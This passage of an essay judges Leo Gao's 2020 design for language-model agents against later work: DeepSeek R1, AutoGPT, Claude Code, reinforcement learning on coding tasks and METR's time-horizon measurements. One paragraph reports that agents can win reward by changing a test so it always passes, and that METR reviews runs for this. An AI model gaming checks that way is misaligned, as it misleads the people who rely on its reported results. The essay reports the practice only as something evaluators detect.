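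The value function was also a problem. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried Monte Carlo tree search early in its work on R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025, and gave up on it. In DeepSeek's version, the search ran over the tokens of an answer, and a second model, the value model, estimated how promising each unfinished answer was. It is difficult to tell from half a proof whether the rest will work. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), the value model proved hard to train, so R1 could not keep improving through search.

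DeepSeek instead used a method with no value model. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) had the model write a group of complete answers to each problem and checked them with fixed rules. Each answer's training signal was its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two answers out of eight are right, the right ones get about +1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6, and training makes the right ones more likely. R1 reached 79.8% on AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition for school students.

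DeepSeek's failed attempt doesn't prove that tree search can't help. *DeepSearch* (2025) built it into the reinforcement learning of a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. The model averaged 62.95% on mathematics tests, a record for its size, and training took less than a fifth of the computing time. DeepSeek's failure was also not a test of Gao's agent, because DeepSeek was using search to improve a model's answers during training, whereas Gao wanted to plan actions with a finished model. The problem with the value function applies to both.

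Defenders of Gao's idea can reply that trained models still search, but within their written reasoning. Guo and colleagues report that R1 began to check and reconsider its own work during reinforcement learning, without anyone showing it how. It also wrote more for hard problems than for easy ones, while a tree search with a fixed budget does the same amount of work on both. Zuo and colleagues found similar behavior in Qwen-AgentWorld when it predicted what software would do. In 129 samples of its reasoning, it wrote "Wait!" and re-examined a prediction 1,347 times.

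A model that tries an approach, sees it fail and goes back to try another does part of what a tree search does. But it doesn't count what it has tried or track an average reward for each option, and nothing guarantees that it will return to a neglected one. Models also learned to backtrack through reinforcement learning, which Gao's main design did not use. The comparison therefore supports his view that an agent should think through consequences before it acts, but not his method for making it do so.

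### Verdict on claim 3

Claim 3, that a prompted model with no extra training can propose actions, predict their results and value them inside a tree search, is *partly borne out*. RAP shows that the combination can work, and its arithmetic test needed no hand-written rules. But its best results depended on code that encoded the legal moves and measured progress towards the goal, and nobody can write such code for most tasks people would give an agent.

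Gao's design also poorly predicted what builders would do next. Language models did become useful simulators, but the Qwen team got its gains by using one to train agents, and DeepSeek got better reasoning after it abandoned tree search.

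## The agents that came into use, 2023 to 2026

Agent developers mostly dropped Gao's tree search but kept many of the components around it. The first agent of this kind to reach a wide audience was AutoGPT, a free program that the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI launched GPT-4.

### AutoGPT

The user gave AutoGPT a name, a role and up to five goals in plain language. AutoGPT put these into a prompt with a list of commands the model could use, and then ran a loop:

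1. GPT-4 wrote down its thoughts, a short plan, a criticism of the plan and one command, such as a web search or a file to save.
2. The user approved the command, unless they had turned approval off.
3. AutoGPT carried out the command and added the result to the history.
4. It looked up related notes from earlier steps and sent everything back to GPT-4.

GPT-4 could read only about 8,000 tokens at a time, so older steps dropped out of the history. The prompt included a warning about this and an instruction to save anything important to a file. AutoGPT also had the model summarise long web pages, and it could start helper agents for simple jobs. It therefore had nearly every part on Gao's list. According to one member of AutoGPT's chat server, the task newcomers most often tried was making paperclips, which was also Gao's test case.

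AutoGPT asked GPT-4 for the next step and took it, without comparing possible futures. This was close to the direct question that Gao had expected to fail, and it often did fail. AutoGPT would repeat a search, forget that it had finished a sub-task, or keep dividing a goal into smaller ones without completing any of them. One LessWrong commenter concluded that people had solved the problem of creating an agent and lacked only a robust way of "generating ideas/plans that are even vaguely possible". Another thought that better pruning of useless actions, along with lower costs, would probably produce "a full-on AGI".

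Gao noticed the resemblance too. On 9 April 2023 he linked his 2020 post in a LessWrong comment and joked that he was "Schmidhubering the agentic LLM stuff pretty hard". Jürgen Schmidhuber is a computer scientist known for saying that he had AI ideas before the people credited with them.

Gao had the idea before AutoGPT existed, but there is no known evidence that Richards got it from him, and a loop like this is fairly obvious to try once a model can follow instructions. Researchers had already published ReAct, a simpler version in which a model alternates between written reasoning and actions, in 2022.

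### A coding agent at work

Claude Code, which Anthropic first released in 2025, is a better test of Gao's design because people use it for real work. It runs on a programmer's computer, where it can read and edit files and run shell commands. In one example from Anthropic's documentation, a user asks it to fix failing tests.

The model first outputs a command to run the tests. The scaffold runs them and returns an error because an order that should have cost $20.00 came to $19.99. The model searches the code for the function that calculates discounts, opens the file, and finds that the function rounds the price of each item separately. It changes the code to round only the total, then runs the tests again. The first test now passes, but another fails because the invoice page still uses the old rounding. The model fixes the invoice page and runs the tests a third time. They all pass, so it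 writes the user a summary of its changes. The loop ends because this reply doesn't contain another command.

The model tried a change and read the real test results, whereas Gao's agent would have had to predict them. The user could undo a bad edit, because Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it. But Claude Code can't take back an email or restore a customer database it has changed, so an agent still has reason to predict the outcome of those actions first.

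The written state looks much more like what Gao described. Claude Code keeps a transcript of the user's requests, the model's replies and the output of every command. When the transcript gets too long, the scaffold removes old command output and then has the model summarise the rest. This sometimes loses details, so users put lasting instructions in a separate file that Claude Code reads at the start of each session.

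For a larger job, the model can write a task list and hand parts of the work to sub-agents. Each sub-agent starts with its own empty transcript and sends back only a summary. This saves room in the main transcript, which was also Gao's reason for pruning. He described sub-goals but didn't suggest separate agents for them.

| Part | Gao's post (2020) | AutoGPT (2023) | Claude Code (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
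| State | Written record, summarised and pruned | Recent history, files and searchable notes | Transcript, summarised when it gets long |
| Sub-goals | Model splits big actions | Written plan and simple helper agents | Task list and sub-agents |
| Input | Everything converted to text | Text | Text and images |
| Output | Code, shell commands or key presses | Commands from a list, including running code | File edits, code and shell commands |
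| Choosing an action | Search over imagined results | Model picks the next step | Model picks the next step, then reads the real result |
| Training beyond text prediction | Only if prompting falls short | GPT-4's training to follow instructions | Includes reinforcement learning |

Screenshots are an exception to the text-only plan. In *Building AGI Using Language Models*, Gao suggested using something like iGPT, an early OpenAI image model, to convert a screenshot into a written observation. Current models can take in the image itself, which helps when the agent doesn't know in advance which details will matter. If a written description doesn't mention that a button is greyed out, the agent can't tell from the description why clicking it does nothing, but it can check the image.

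### Learning from attempts

The largest omission in Gao's post is reinforcement learning on tasks. The only further training he mentioned was fine-tuning, in a footnote, to get the model to "output the kinds of things we need".

To train a coding agent this way, developers give the model a task in a sealed-off copy of a software project and let it read files and run commands until it finishes. A program then tests the result and assigns a reward. The developers repeat this many times, adjusting the model to make the choices from successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to identify which steps in a 200-step attempt helped. Over enough tasks, the training strengthens habits that tend to come before success, such as rereading an error message or rerunning a test.

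Text prediction teaches these habits less directly. Programmers publish a lot of finished code but rarely the wrong guesses that came before it, so a model trained only on their text gets many more solutions than complete records of someone finding one. The text also contains few examples of the mistakes language models typically make, which are the ones an agent needs to recover from.

OpenAI used reinforcement learning on real coding tasks to train codex-1, the model behind its Codex agent at launch in May 2025. The model learned to keep running tests until they passed.

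The LessWrong commenter who suggested verbal feedback as a reward signal in 2020 came closer than Gao did to describing how later models were trained, though verbal feedback is only part of that training. Human ratings helped turn GPT-4 into a model that follows instructions, but much of the reward for coding agents comes from automatic checks.

An agent can pass an automatic check and earn the reward without doing the job, for example by changing a test so that it always passes. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, looks for such cheating whenever it tests a model. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, software and staff flag suspicious runs, and several people review them before the scores are final.

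Reinforcement learning is also harder to use where nobody can check the answer quickly, such as in choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, credits reinforcement learning with driving the gains in coding and mathematics. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. But the newest models have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on that task within a year.

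### Training or scaffold?

AutoGPT had a goal, a memory, sub-tasks and access to tools, and still got stuck. Claude Code has similar parts and a much stronger model, so the model seems the likelier reason for the improvement. But Claude Code also has a better scaffold and a narrower job, so we can't tell from comparing the two how much each change contributed.

METR's tests come closer to separating the model's contribution from the scaffold's. METR puts each model into a scaffold that gives it tools and runs the loop. It then measures the system's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the system completes half the time. Some of METR's scaffolds are simple, including a version of ReAct. In early 2026 METR also tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, and neither model did significantly better than in METR's own scaffolds.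 So the commercial products' extra features added little on these tasks.

METR (2026) moved its tests to new software in January while enlarging its task set from 170 to 228 tasks. The estimated horizons changed, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs, and relatively little because of the new software. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, since METR wasn't trying to find the best scaffold.

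A scaffold could matter more in a job that lasts weeks, where the agent has to remember a decision from the first day. METR's tasks are self-contained and do little to test this. Each of these comparisons is also between two working scaffolds. Without any scaffold, the model could suggest a correction to the shop's code but couldn't run the tests.

Models are also getting harder to separate from their scaffolds. Meta trained the model Muse Spark 1.2 together with its scaffold. A model trained in a particular loop can learn when to use its tools and what to write in its notes, and it may do worse in a different loop. In Gao's design, the model is a finished component that someone adds software to later.

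The evidence suggests that agents improved more because of better models than better scaffolds. Reinforcement learning may not explain all of the models' improvement, because newer models have usually had better text-prediction training too. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, attribute the longer horizons to better reasoning, better use of tools, and greater reliability, including the ability to adapt after a mistake. Both kinds of training can improve reasoning, but reinforcement learning on tasks more directly rewards recovering from mistakes, which was AutoGPT's greatest weakness.

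### How long a task can agents do?

GPT-4, the model AutoGPT used, had a time horizon of about five minutes. By March 2025 the best models had reached about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

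A 27-hour horizon is measured in the time people take, and agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster. The human times come from skilled contractors who are new to the project, so an employee who knows the code would often be quicker. As METR points out, most jobs are also messier than its tasks, and agents do worse on messy work.

Two outside checks mostly support the trend but not the exact numbers. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, included the uncertainty in human completion times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the contractors were unusually fast or slow, so a horizon measured at 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

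Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. So some of the early growth after AutoGPT looks more impressive on METR's chart than it was.

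Results on everyday work are much lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed tasks from the company's researchers without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). In these figures, success varied more with the kind of work than with its length. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

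The agents can also be expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers ran up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

### Gao on reliability

In August 2024, when agents were still much weaker, Gao wrote on LessWrong that unreliability was one reason his AI timelines were longer than some other people's. He argued that a tool that works 90% of the time makes a good demonstration but isn't much use for automation, because the user spends too long fixing its mistakes. His 2020 post makes no similar argument. Its main question was whether the model would be good enough at predicting the world.

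A time horizon at 50% success doesn't show the problem Gao described. GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks near that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Users often don't know in advance which group a task falls into, so they have to check all the work.

METR's method makes it possible to estimate what higher reliability costs. METR fits a curve that can be written as

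P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is how long the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the model succeeds half the time), and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon was roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon, which makes β about 0.86. If the same ratio holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, it can do tasks of about 5 hours with 80% reliability. For 99% reliability, the curve gives a task length of about 8 minutes.

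The 8-minute figure is a rough guess. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more short tasks to measure them, and Fithian found that length barely affects difficulty for tasks around 8 minutes long. But the calculation shows why an agent can finish a three-day programming job and still be a poor choice for work that has to succeed every time.

Agents may do even worse on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares OpenAI's internal results with an extrapolation of METR's trend to September 2026. The extrapolation gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success, which is 133 times Naam's central estimate of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's own tasks. The 26.7 hours is projected from a broader capability index, so the size of the gap depends partly on how accurate that projection is. Naam also discusses the objection that some of the tasks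 researchers give agents may be impossible.

Gao was right that unreliability would limit how useful agents are, but it less clearly justifies much longer timelines. According to METR, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends. If both double every 3.6 months and the 50% horizon is five times as long as the 80% horizon, the 80% horizon is only about 8 months behind. On the same curve, 99% reliability would lag by a little over two years. These delays apply to well-specified tasks that a computer can check, and progress on OpenAI's messier tasks could be slower.

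### Verdicts on claims 4 and 5

Claim 4, that state, sub-goals, inputs and outputs can all pass through text, is *borne out*. Claude Code can find and fix a bug using only text, and it summarises its written record much as Gao described. Direct image input makes the text-only design a less accurate picture of current agents, but it doesn't contradict Gao, who claimed only that conversion to text was possible.

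Claim 5, that fine-tuning is a fallback if prompting is not enough, is *partly borne out*. Prompting fell short, and further training helped a great deal. But Gao expected to need it only if examples and polite requests failed, while developers made it a standard part of building agents. Even AutoGPT, the closest thing to his prompted agent, ran on a model that OpenAI had already trained to follow instructions. Developers trained later agents not only to produce the right kind of output but also to finish the task, by rewarding them when they did.
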